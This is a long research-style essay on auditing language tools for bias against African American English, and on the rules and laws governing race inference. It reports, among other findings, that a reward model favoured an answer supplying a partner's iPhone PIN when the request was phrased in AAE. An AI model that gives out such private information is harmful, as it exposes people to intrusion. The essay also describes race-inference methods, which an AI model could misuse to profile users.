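Dorn and colleagues used human ratings to test programs that detect emotions in text, which companies apply to product reviews, mental health and hiring. They selected 875 tweets from 2.7 million posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. About half of the 875 had a high density of African American English (AAE) features. Twelve people rated each of seven emotions from 1 (absent) to 3 (strong). Three were African Americans fluent in AAE, and the other nine didn't speak it. For the high-density tweets, the researchers treated only the three AAE speakers' ratings as correct.

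SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the low-density tweets that weren't angry and in 60% of the high-density ones. Chance can't explain that 35-point gap, because its standard error would be about 6.5 points even if each half had only 100 tweets without anger. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on high-density tweets as on low-density ones. It also missed joy four times as often in the high-density tweets.

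The choice of annotators affected the labels. In high-density tweets, the nine outsiders saw more disgust than the speakers did. Across emotions, the n-word was more strongly associated with the outsiders' ratings (an average coefficient of 0.29) than with the speakers' (0.17). The better models' predictions also agreed more with the outsiders' ratings than with the speakers' for joy, anger and disgust, so an audit that relied on outsiders would probably have found fewer errors.

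The exact error rates are less certain than the direction of the gap. A single speaker labelled about a quarter of the high-density tweets. The researchers counted an emotion as present whenever a classifier such as SpanEmo scored it at least 0.05, and a stricter cut-off would lower both error rates and might change the gap. Outsiders helped to label the low-density tweets, so using the three speakers' ratings for both halves would make the comparison fairer.

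The study also doesn't quite follow Garg and colleagues' advice, because people labelled the emotions but a program decided which tweets were dense in AAE. Human dialect labels are rarer, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) has something close to them. Three native speakers read 2,000 examples and judged whether each original tweet was natural AAE. They all agreed on 87% of the tweets. However, none of them came from the South, so they might reject forms that are ordinary in Georgia or Louisiana. If there is no principled boundary around AAE, as Blodgett has suggested, more annotators would better show where speakers disagree but wouldn't settle every case.

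Human labeling is practical for a test set. Dorn and colleagues' annotators read tweets about 2,300 times in total, which would take about 19 hours at half a minute per reading. Reading all 2.7 million tweets once at that speed would take 22,500 hours. The labels also describe only the text, not the writer's race.

### Pairs that differ only in dialect

Comparing pairs of texts that have the same meaning but differ in dialect, as in matched guise probing, avoids the assumption used in the 2019 audits that two groups of users are equally abusive. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues used such pairs to test 17 reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training so that it learns to give the ones people prefer.

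Researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) using rules for grammar and spelling. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAE. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was significant for 12 of the models. One model picked a refusal for "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but picked an answer that supplied a PIN for "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

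Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that each answer received in the two dialects. All 17 models gave higher scores to the SAE versions. But when they repeated this with 2,365 pairs written by people, only six favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE, and two showed no significant preference. One model, SOLAR, went from a moderate preference for SAE (Cohen's *d* of 0.47) to a larger one for AAE (0.65).

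The reward models may have penalised awkward translations as well as AAE. When AAE-speaking linguistics students assessed the spelling rules in earlier work, they rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. However, the human-written pairs were mostly tweets, and the models scored them as answers without any prompts. The two tests differ in both realism and the kind of text, so the results can't show which difference mattered. Paying AAE speakers to rewrite the original prompts and answers would separate the two effects.

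*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites work in which artificial AAE led researchers to underestimate dialect bias. Its own dataset therefore starts with real tweets, which Google's Gemini translated into SAE, giving 17,479 usable pairs. Because the SAE is machine-written, a model might favour it for being polished rather than for being standard.

Using pairs doesn't remove the need for the 2016 model either, because these tweets come from the TwitterAAE corpus, as do most of Mire and colleagues' human-written pairs. The 2026 paper describes its source as tweets from African American accounts, although the corpus doesn't record users' race. A pair test doesn't need that claim, because it can show that a program treats one version worse regardless of who wrote the tweet.

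### Counting expressions

Resende labels expressions instead of people or whole texts. The researchers typed out the more than 1,800 entries in *Black Talk*, a dictionary recommended by the editors of a forthcoming Oxford dictionary of AAE. They counted how many of its expressions appeared in each sentence from tweets, YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews. They then tested whether this count predicted the scores given by three toxicity tools and three sentiment tools.

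Perspective's toxicity scores were higher when any of the three kinds of text contained more of the listed expressions, after controls for grammar and for word categories such as swearing. For Detoxify Unbiased, a version of Detoxify meant to reduce bias, the effect was significant in film reviews and interviews but not in tweets. Leaving out sentences with swear words made no significant difference to the results. In tweets, however, swearing had a much larger effect on Perspective's scores than the listed expressions (a coefficient of 0.86, against 0.22).

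In the interviews, the researchers also found 243 pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. The sentence with the worse score contained more of the listed expressions in 77% of pairs and fewer in 12%. The pattern was much weaker in the film reviews, at 48% and 37%. Sentence length may explain some of this, since a longer sentence has room for more listed expressions and more words that a tool scores badly.

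A bigger problem is that the list may not distinguish AAE from other English. The 142 interviews with African Americans contained an average of 434 listed expressions each, while 39 interviews with white people in Ohio contained an average of 480. The rates per sentence were nearly the same, at about 0.96 and 0.97. In the film reviews, the rate was about 1.03 per sentence both for reviewers the researchers took to be African American and for everyone else.

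Many of the matches are presumably ordinary words that also have an AAE meaning, and counting them doesn't show which meaning the speaker intended. The dictionary would work better if AAE speakers checked a sample of matches and removed entries that mostly produce false matches. Until then, the study shows that tools react to the words on this list, but not necessarily to AAE.

Counting takes little work once someone has compiled the dictionary, and developers can use it to find particular words that a tool mishandles without assigning a race to anyone who uses them. The method misses grammar that isn't in the dictionary, as well as new slang unless someone keeps the list up to date.

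### Measures without correct answers

For measures that need no ground truth, Garg and colleagues cite Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*. That paper is about software that labels photographs. Aka and colleagues wanted to know whether a label such as "bike" goes with "man" more than with "woman", without paying people to check millions of images. They define an association gap for a label $y$ and two groups $x_1$ and $x_2$:

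$$G(y) = A(x_1, y) - A(x_2, y)$$

Here $A$ can be any measure of how often two labels occur together. They recommend normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often the labels occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$A(x, y) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

It is 0 if the labels occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always do. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reverse the direction.)

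For example, $x_1$ could be AAE, $x_2$ SAE, and $y$ the label "toxic". Suppose a filter flags 200 of 1,000 AAE posts and 900 of 9,000 SAE posts. For AAE, $p(x,y)$ is 0.02, but it would be 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011 if dialect and label were independent. The association is ln(0.02/0.011)/−ln(0.02), or about 0.15. For SAE it is about −0.04, so the gap is 0.19.

Without the normalisation, the gap would be the logarithm of 2, because the filter flags AAE twice as often (20% against 10%). That is easier to understand than 0.19. Normalisation is more useful when software can assign thousands of labels. In Aka and colleagues' tests, the unnormalised version mostly ranked rare labels at the top, since a handful of images can produce an extreme ratio. Aka and colleagues leave open whether their measure is useful for systems with only a few labels, which include most toxicity filters. It might better suit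 an emotion classifier with 27 categories.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues prove in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* that a related measure for text, based on mutual information, is close to an odds ratio, so standard confidence intervals can show how uncertain a result is. In the example above, the odds ratio is 2.25, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 2.7.

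The example still required somebody to decide which posts were in AAE. Aka and colleagues took "man" and "woman" from the predictions of the system they were testing, so frequent failures to recognise women would distort the audit. An auditor who used the TwitterAAE model for the dialect labels would face the problem that Garg and colleagues wanted to avoid. Of Garg and colleagues' two suggestions, human dialect labels can replace the dialect model, and Aka and colleagues' measure removes the need to know which posts are toxic.

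Because this method doesn't use correct answers, the gap would be 0.19 whether all the flagged posts were abusive or none were. Davidson and colleagues' 2019 comparison of flagging rates had the same weakness, and a more complex formula doesn't fix it.

Comparing a post in African American English (AAE) with its translation into Standard American English (SAE) helps measure bias because both versions should get the same label, whatever the right label is. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six language models by asking whether each post was positive, negative or neutral. Because a poor translation could change the label, the researchers also had Gemini translate the SAE versions back into AAE. They counted only posts whose back-translation received the same label as the original and was judged natural by AAE speakers. Between 13% and 48% of these posts, depending on the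 model, received a different label in SAE.

These figures show disagreement but not its direction. A model that rated AAE more positively than SAE would score as badly as one that rated it more negatively. Some of the disagreement may also be inconsistency. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would give the two versions different labels in two-thirds of the pairs, without any bias against AAE. The two worst models often changed their label between two AAE versions of the same post. Running the same test on two SAE versions of each post would show how much disagreement any rewording causes.

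### How many Black users does the bias harm?

None of these methods shows how many Black users the bias affects. Suppose a pair test finds that a filter wrongly flags harmless posts 10 percentage points more often in AAE than in SAE, and that Black users write 100,000 harmless posts. The bias causes about 500 extra flags if 5% of those posts are in AAE and about 3,000 if 30% are, but the pair test gives the same result either way.

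Bias against a dialect can point in the opposite direction from bias against a race. In Törnberg's dialect test, all 19 models rated the writers of AAE texts as less hireable, by 31 percentage points on average. In a separate test using biographies that were identical except for the names, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to spot. Depending on which test it ran, a company could conclude that its model slightly favours Black applicants or that it penalises them. To find out what happens to real Black applicants, the company would need to know who they are and what their applications look like.

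Many decisions about dialect bias don't require race data. A developer who finds that a filter misclassifies sentences with habitual *be* can fix it without knowing how many Black users write it, and a company can choose the model with the smallest gap between dialects. The company does need race data to say how much a filter harms Black users or whether a fix has helped them, and to find harm that doesn't depend on dialect.

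The most direct solution is for a platform to ask a random sample of users to volunteer their race. People who understand the relevant dialects could then judge which of those users' posts are harmless, and the platform could compare how often its filter flags harmless posts from each racial group. This would show whether the filter wrongly flags Black users more often, without inferring anyone's race from their writing. If the platform also labelled the posts by dialect, it could measure how much of any racial gap remains among posts in the same dialect.

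Such a survey would have to be fairly large. Suppose the filter flags 12% of harmless posts by Black users and 8% of those by other users. With one post per person, the platform would need about 880 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 9% of respondents are Black, as in Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's survey, the platform would need about 9,800 respondents in total. Using several posts from each person would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because one person's posts tend to be similar.

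People who answer the survey may also differ from people who don't. Black users whose posts the platform has often deleted may trust it less and decline to answer, and the survey would then understate the harm. The platform can check for this without knowing the race of anyone who declined, by comparing how often it had flagged the people who answered and the people who didn't.

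## Rules for building and releasing race and dialect classifiers

A platform can ask its own users about their race, but outside researchers rarely can. Some have trained programs to estimate race from people's posts, and then had to decide who else could use those programs. Apart from the law, the limits on this work come from researchers' own release conditions, platforms' contracts with developers, university ethics boards and professional codes.

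### A race classifier trained on profile descriptions

In *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2021) wanted a classifier that would help public health researchers compare tweets with ordinary surveys, which usually record race. Surveying users is expensive, so they searched eight years of Twitter's 1% sample for profile descriptions containing words such as "black", "latina" or "asian", and found 2.67 million users.

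Many of these people weren't describing their race. The researchers filtered out lists of colours, plural phrases such as "white people", 286 common phrases such as "black sheep", and anything in quotation marks. They also scored the surrounding words, so that "Black farmer" counted as a better self-report than "Black beans farmer". In a hand-labelled sample, the filters raised the share of genuine self-reports from 76.7% to 86.8%, so about one label in eight was still wrong.

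The classifiers learned from these users' names or recent tweets and could use any word, not just features of AAE. On a version of Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's survey corpus with four equal-sized groups, the best classifier classified 52.6% of users correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

### The case for releasing it

Wood-Doughty and colleagues think the public health benefits are clear, but they are less comfortable about consent. Twitter told users that their posts were public, but many may not know what researchers do with them. University ethics boards in the United States, called institutional review boards (IRBs), generally exempt passive monitoring of public posts, and this study was exempt too. The people in the training data had at least put their race in a public profile, but the classifier can later be used on people who may have chosen not to disclose theirs.

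In the worst case the researchers consider, someone uses the predictions to track or harass minority users. They suggest the benefits may still outweigh that risk because moderators could use the same open tools against automated harassment. They also argue that harassment is already so widespread that the tools would do more good than harm in the hands of researchers and moderators.

Neither reason is very strong. Moderators can act on abusive messages, but a person compiling a list of Black users doesn't have to send any. Knowing that harassment is common also doesn't help us estimate how much worse it would get if harassers could find their targets more easily. The researchers' release policy is more cautious than these arguments require.

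Wood-Doughty and colleagues also warn that people may treat a description of how a group writes as a standard for how its members should write. They note that the four categories leave out multiracial people and smaller groups such as Pacific Islanders. They expect anyone who uses the classifier to account for classification errors, which in a small sample can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

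### What gating can prevent

Wood-Doughty and colleagues published their code but share the trained models and labelled user IDs only with academic researchers who have ethics board approval and accept a usage agreement. The agreement allows analysis of populations and forbids analysis of individual users, including targeting them by race.

These conditions bind only people who ask for the files. They stop a harasser with no university post from downloading a ready-made classifier, and they let the researchers keep track of who has a copy. They can't prevent an approved researcher from passing it on. They also don't restrict access to the method, because the public code is meant to help others collect new data and train new models.

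The ethics board is a weaker check than it sounds. *Understanding Lexical Biases when Identifying Gang-related Social Media Communications* (2023) describes a board that exempts analysis of public Twitter data from approval and review, so the researchers wrote their own ethics statement. Under US federal regulations, boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board can therefore do its job properly without asking who might misuse a classifier later. The requirement probably does more to show that an applicant belongs to an institution than to test what the applicant wants to do.

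Sharing user IDs instead of tweets gives users some control, because nobody can retrieve the tweets of a deleted account. By 2019, about 41% of the accounts in the researchers' filtered dataset were no longer available. But deleting an account does not affect a model already trained on its tweets.

Blodgett and colleagues released the TwitterAAE model openly. This let critics inspect its word probabilities and made the 2019 audits easy to carry out. It also let researchers treat the scores as race, despite its creators' warnings. A usage agreement could have required researchers to check the scores against self-reported race first, though this would have slowed audits. The case for restricting access is stronger for Wood-Doughty and colleagues' classifier because it predicts a person's race rather than a dialect score.

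### What X lets developers infer

Wood-Doughty and colleagues based part of their agreement on Twitter's developer terms, which prohibited efforts to "target, segment, or profile individuals" by race. X's *Developer Agreement* (2025) still prohibits this unless X approves it in writing. Under X's stricter *Restricted Use Cases*, developers may never "derive or infer" a user's racial or ethnic origin, or store such an inference. They may do aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as user IDs or usernames.

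Estimating a racial average without breaking X's rules seems difficult, because the usual method is to score each user and then average the scores. Even if a researcher deleted each score immediately and kept only a running total, scoring the user would still be a forbidden inference on a strict reading. In its plain-language summary, X says only that aggregate research "may be allowed". A list of user IDs labelled by race, like the one Wood-Doughty and colleagues share, seems to fall outside the exception for aggregate research because it stores identifiers.

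None of these rules mentions dialect. Scoring posts for AAE without drawing conclusions about race probably doesn't break the rule on racial origin, but using the scores to label users as Black probably does.

Other rules could still block a dialect study:

- Developers may use location data only to identify the place tagged in a post. Matching coordinates to census figures, as Blodgett and colleagues did in 2016, would seem to break this rule.
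- Under X's *Developer Policy*, researchers need written permission to publish findings that identify content violating X's policies. This would cover many audits of hate speech filters.
- X's summary prohibits training machine-learning models on its data, except for X's own Grok. The full agreement prohibits this only for "foundation or frontier" models, so it is unclear whether a small dialect classifier is allowed.

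X's developer terms address profiling and surveillance more directly than a researcher's usage agreement can. X can audit developers' records and cut off their access, and it forbids them to supply posts to government bodies whose main work includes surveillance. But the terms don't bind X itself. Its privacy policy, according to a copy at ConductAtlas (2026), says it may use sensitive personal information to make inferences about users where the law permits, though this doesn't show that X infers race. X's *Targeting of Sensitive Categories* also forbids advertisers to target people by racial or ethnic origin.

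### The end of free research access

The price of data has probably restricted this research more than the wording of any rule. In February 2023, Twitter told academics it would end free access to a tool that had given them data on about 10 million tweets a month. By November, researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform, according to The Japan Times (2023). Dang, who reported the story for Reuters, adds that most of the 167 researchers surveyed feared being sued.

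Nieman Lab reported that the new Enterprise plans cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month. Researchers previously had cheap access to a 10% sample of all tweets. The most expensive new plan offered 80% less data for about 400 times the price. X has since introduced a pay-per-use option, described in its *Developer PPU Agreement*, which may suit small studies better.

These reports don't include a count of the affected projects that concerned dialect. But Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 experiments and Kondapally and colleagues' 2026 experiments both used tweets from 2013. This is partly for convenience, since researchers were already reusing that collection when access was free, but the collection is also much harder to replace now.

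Researchers' access to X's data may improve in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X agreed in July to give eligible researchers free access to public data within six months. The agreement provides this access only for research on systemic risks in the European Union, so a study of how X treats AAE writers in Chicago would not easily fit. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States has joined Musk's attempt to overturn the €120 million fine that preceded the plan.

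Free access may not provide the right data either. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, compared what Instagram and TikTok users saw with what the platforms' research tools returned. The tools left out information such as moderation labels. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they had violated the platform's terms. An auditor checking whether a filter wrongly removes AAE needs to see the removed posts. If X's tool has similar gaps, researchers with free access could still be unable to check this.

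### Hiring people who understand the tweets

*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes a different kind of safeguard, paying people from the community to interpret the data. Desmond Patton, a social work researcher at Columbia University, and his colleagues studied tweets by young people in Chicago who suggested online that they had links to gangs. They wanted software to detect aggression and grief so that outreach workers could step in before an argument led to a shooting. The software didn't infer anyone's race, but the tweets came from young people of colour and many were in AAE. Police could have used the same software to monitor Black teenagers.

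A violence prevention organisation helped the team find two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs. Columbia hired them, and they began by explaining 185 tweets. One post that seemed to be about a killing was, they recognised, lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. They explained that some users referred to marijuana by the name of a rival they claimed to have killed. Social work students used these explanations to label more tweets, and the two men helped settle the students' disagreements.

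Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, tested whether general AAE data could replace data from this community. They trained numerical representations of words on 1.1 million tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' AAE corpus, then used them in a classifier that labeled tweets as aggression, loss or other. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 61.2 out of 100. Starting from random numbers instead gave 62.9, and representations trained on about a million tweets from the same Chicago network gave 67.2. General AAE data was evidently a poor substitute for data from this community.

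The project's safeguards have limits too. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that two people can't represent a whole community, and the two men sometimes disagreed about what a tweet meant. They also couldn't consent on behalf of the people who wrote the tweets. In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) report that the team asked users for informed consent and got no replies. The team went ahead but excluded anyone whose account was or became private.

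### Keeping the data from the police

Frey and colleagues chose to share their data and methods with community organisations instead of with the police. They cite evidence that practices such as social media surveillance bring people of colour into disproportionate contact with the police and lead to higher rates of incarceration. They also depended on organisations that would lose the community's trust if working with researchers led to arrests.

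The team encrypted its collection and altered the tweets it quoted so that nobody could find them by searching. Chang and colleagues offered tweet IDs only to researchers who signed an agreement stating their intended use. Blandfort and colleagues decided to release only features extracted from the text and images of 1,851 tweets. The text features include single words and pairs of adjacent words, so if these were readable, someone could perhaps reconstruct a short tweet.

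Chang and colleagues didn't completely separate their work from the police. They left violence prevention organisations to decide "if and when to involve law enforcement". DARPA, a US military research agency, partly funded the work, although nothing suggests that it wanted the data for surveillance.

The classifier's error rate is another reason to restrict its use. Annotators considered only 38% of the tweets that Chang and colleagues' best system labelled aggressive to be aggressive. A mislabelled tweet wastes a minute of an outreach worker's time, but it could do far more harm if it led the police to investigate a teenager.

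The team's promises don't bind anybody else. *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter* (2016) investigated software for identifying gang members' profiles, partly because it could "enable better surveillance". A police department could build something similar without contacting Columbia.

### Saying who is harmed

*Language (Technology) is Power*, which Blodgett wrote with Solon Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Hanna Wallach in 2020, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many didn't explain what was wrong with the bias they measured. Blodgett and her co-authors ask researchers to state what kinds of system behaviour are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They also want researchers to study how language relates to social hierarchy and to engage with the people a system affects.

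Writing down who is harmed would have made the 2019 audits clearer. A researcher who does this may realise that the harmed group is people who write African American English, and that the study doesn't need a race classifier.

The request has no force of its own. It matters only if reviewers, funders or colleagues insist on an answer.

### The professional code

The main professional body for this research, the Association for Computational Linguistics, adopted the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics in 2020. Under the code, computing professionals should avoid harm, not discriminate, and respect privacy, including when they merge collections of data, as in a model that combines tweets with census records. But the code has no specific rule on inferring race, so two researchers could follow it in good faith and reach opposite decisions about releasing a classifier.

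The association has more practical influence over what researchers publish. Its review system gives authors a checklist that asks about the risks of their work, whether an ethics board approved their data collection, and whether they used existing data and software as the creators intended. Anyone who uses TwitterAAE scores as race labels should find the last question hard to answer. The checklist doesn't apply to companies or police forces that never submit a paper.

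### When nobody needs to build a classifier

Most of these rules assume that a person has to build or obtain a classifier before inferring race. But someone could paste twenty posts into a general language model and ask for the author's likely race, without training data or ethics review. The guess might be poor, but a person choosing whom to harass can tolerate many mistakes.

General models weaken gating more than they weaken the other rules, because withholding a classifier from 2021 achieves little if someone who wants it can use a general model instead. Wood-Doughty and colleagues still have a good reason to protect their labelled user IDs, which may now be more sensitive than the classifier, because a chatbot can't supply a ready-made list of thousands of accounts sorted by race.

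X's ban is better suited to general models because it covers the inference, whatever software makes it, but it is hard to enforce. X can see which posts a developer downloads, but it would need an audit to find out what the developer asked a language model about them. Someone who copies a few posts by hand from the app may never have accepted the developer terms.

The Chicago team's restrictions can still keep its labels and its selection of users from the police, but not the original posts, which were public. A police department could now give those posts to a general model without training its own. Local experts would still be useful for checking the results, since a model could easily mistake song lyrics for a threat.

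Companies that run language models could make the models refuse to guess a person's race. This would protect people from casual users of those services, but not from someone running an open model on their own computer. It also wouldn't stop a model from ranking AAE writers lower when nobody has asked about race, the bias Hofmann and colleagues found.

The question of who is harmed, and how, applies as much to a chatbot prompt as to a trained classifier. But a landlord who uses a chatbot to rank tenants has no peer reviewer and will probably have to answer that question only if the law requires it.

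## What discrimination, privacy and defamation law allow

No major US or EU law mentions dialect scores, so a platform that scores posts for AAE, or a landlord whose chatbot marks applicants down for it, must follow the rules on race. Regulators accept some estimates of race. In US lending, they made their own because the law often stops lenders from recording applicants' race.

### Race from a surname and an address

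The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race. Regulation B, which implements the act, also generally forbids them to ask about an applicant's race, except for home mortgages. An official checking whether a bank charges Black customers more for car loans therefore usually has no record of which customers are Black.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises lenders, filled the gap with a method that Elliott and colleagues had proposed in 2009, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the calculation. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname, according to the census, and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. For surname $s$, area $g$ and racial group $r$, the probability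 is

$$p(r \mid g, s) = \frac{p(r \mid s)\, q(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} p(r' \mid s)\, q(g \mid r')}$$

Here $p(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to group $r$, and $q(g \mid r)$ is the share of the group's national population that lives in area $g$. The denominator adds up the same product for all six groups, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In the CFPB's example, 22.22% of Americans named Smith are Black. California has 6.03% of the country's Black adults but 11.92% of all adults, so learning that a Smith lives there lowers the probability that they are Black to 16.61%. The CFPB used much smaller areas, mostly block groups, which Blodgett and colleagues also used. Suppose Smith lives in a block group with 800 Black adults, 200 white adults and nobody else. Multiplying the share of Smiths who are Black by the share of the country's Black adults who live in that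 block group gives 0.2222 × 800/27.5 million. The same calculation for white adults gives 0.7335 × 200/157.4 million, about a seventh as large, so the probability that this Smith is Black is about 87%.

### The errors regulators accepted

The CFPB could test the method on 190,435 mortgage applications because mortgage lenders do record race. The method's AUC for Black applicants was 0.954, compared with 0.870 for the best text-only model in Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's survey corpus. Its correlation with reported race was 0.70, while Sap and colleagues found 0.21 for the dialect score of a single tweet. The samples differ, but a name and address seem to reveal much more about race than a tweet does.

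The estimates were still poor labels for individuals. Only 4,630 of the 11,871 Black applicants (39%) had an estimated probability of being Black of 80% or more, and 580 of the 5,210 applicants who met that cut-off weren't Black. The method was close to useless for Native American and multiracial applicants, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.05.

The CFPB therefore avoided cut-offs and added up the probabilities, so that two applicants who each have a 50% chance of being Black count as one Black applicant. This gave an estimate of 14,262 Black applicants, about 20% too many. The CFPB suggests this may be because mortgage applicants are more often white than the population that the census figures describe.

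The formula also assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. If Black people named Jones tend to cluster in one neighbourhood, the estimates for that neighbourhood will be inaccurate. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction proposed by Greengard and Gelman, who used voter files that record names and places together.

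These errors can make a racial gap look larger or smaller than it is. The CFPB warned that cut-offs can make a gap look smaller. But according to F&I and Showroom's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015), its officials acknowledged in internal documents that their method might overestimate disparities in car loans. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues tested a newer statistical correction on North Carolina voters and cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

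Regulators could tolerate such errors because they were comparing groups of borrowers, and the CFPB treated the statistics as only one factor in a review. A lender that used the same probability to reject an applicant would be deciding on the basis of race, which the Act forbids. BISG is therefore a precedent for using a dialect proxy only to compare groups, and only after someone has checked the proxy against reported race, as the CFPB did with BISG.

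### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. It alleged that Meta had let advertisers use race and other protected characteristics to choose who could see housing advertisements. It also objected to a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and to the algorithms that decided which eligible users saw an advertisement.

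Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads. It also had to build a system to make the demographic makeup of the people who saw each housing ad, including their race, closer to that of the people eligible to see it. Meta had no record of most users' race, so the system had to estimate it.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta ran BISG on surnames and zip codes to estimate users' race. The settlement defines variance as half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the actual audience, with both shares counted in advertisement views. Suppose the eligible audience is 20% Black, 15% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, and the actual audience is 12%,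 13%, 65% and 10%. The differences are 8, 2, 10 and 0 points, so the variance is 10%. Targets that the Justice Department announced in January 2023 required 81% of housing advertisements to have a variance of 10% or less for estimated race by the end of that year.

According to a report by the settlement's outside reviewer, on the Justice Department's website, Meta used a 50% cut-off for its race estimates. In the CFPB's mortgage sample, a 50% cut-off would have correctly identified about 60% of Black applicants, and 27% of the people it labelled Black would not have been Black. Meta's accuracy may be better or worse, but the settlement did not require near-perfect labels.

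In *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023), Meta stresses that the part of the system that adjusts delivery never receives an individual's estimated race. It receives audience totals, with random noise added so that nobody can trace them to one person, and limited information about the viewer. The system goes further than an audit because the estimates affect who sees the next advertisement, but no user has a race label in the auction.

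Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical campaigns, with and without the system. Variance fell under the system, but the campaigns reached fewer people and cost more per person. Because the settlement counts views rather than people, Meta could improve its score by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same Black users, or by showing it less to white users. In the researchers' tests, splitting the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

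The settlement relied on estimated race to measure ad delivery, but it barred Meta from offering housing advertisers any targeting option that would "directly describe or relate to" a protected characteristic such as race. Court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Justice Department accused Meta of both kinds of discrimination that US law recognises. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of race. Disparate impact is using a rule that looks neutral but harms one racial group more than others, without a good enough reason for the rule. Race proxies matter most in disparate-impact cases, because someone has to show how the rule affects each group.

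Federal agencies are now abandoning disparate impact cases. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* cites an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed it from Regulation B, which had included it since 1977 as the "effects test". The rule took effect on July 21. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau had never before taken the position that the credit law doesn't cover disparate impact, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change.

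The rule does not settle the law, even on credit. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicts lawsuits that could take years, and lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that have their own strict rules.

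Housing law is separate. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) reports the bureau's statement that the Fair Housing Act and state disparate-impact laws remain unchanged. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and an agency can't overrule that decision. Federal officials may bring fewer such cases, but tenants can still sue.

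A landlord whose chatbot ranks AAE writers lower could face a claim even if the landlord never considered race. The applicant would have to show that the ranking harms Black applicants as a group. Paired messages could show that the chatbot penalizes the dialect, but the court would also need evidence, perhaps from BISG or self-reports, that Black applicants to that landlord write in it more often than others do.

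### When a guess about race becomes sensitive data in the EU

Article 9(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive Data Under the CJEU's Spotlight*, prohibits processing "personal data revealing racial or ethnic origin", along with data on health, religion and several other subjects. Lawyers call these special categories. To process such data, a company needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent, as well as the legal basis required for any personal data.

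In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that the ban covers data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information. To prevent corruption, Lithuania required certain people to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and published the declarations online. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* explains that the court considered publishing a partner's name to involve special-category data because the name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* interprets the ruling as also covering information that may reveal racial or ethnic origin.

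A habitual *be* is much weaker evidence of race than a partner's name is of sexual orientation, but two later rulings make it harder for a platform to argue that a dialect score therefore reveals nothing. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online pharmacy orders as health data even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else.

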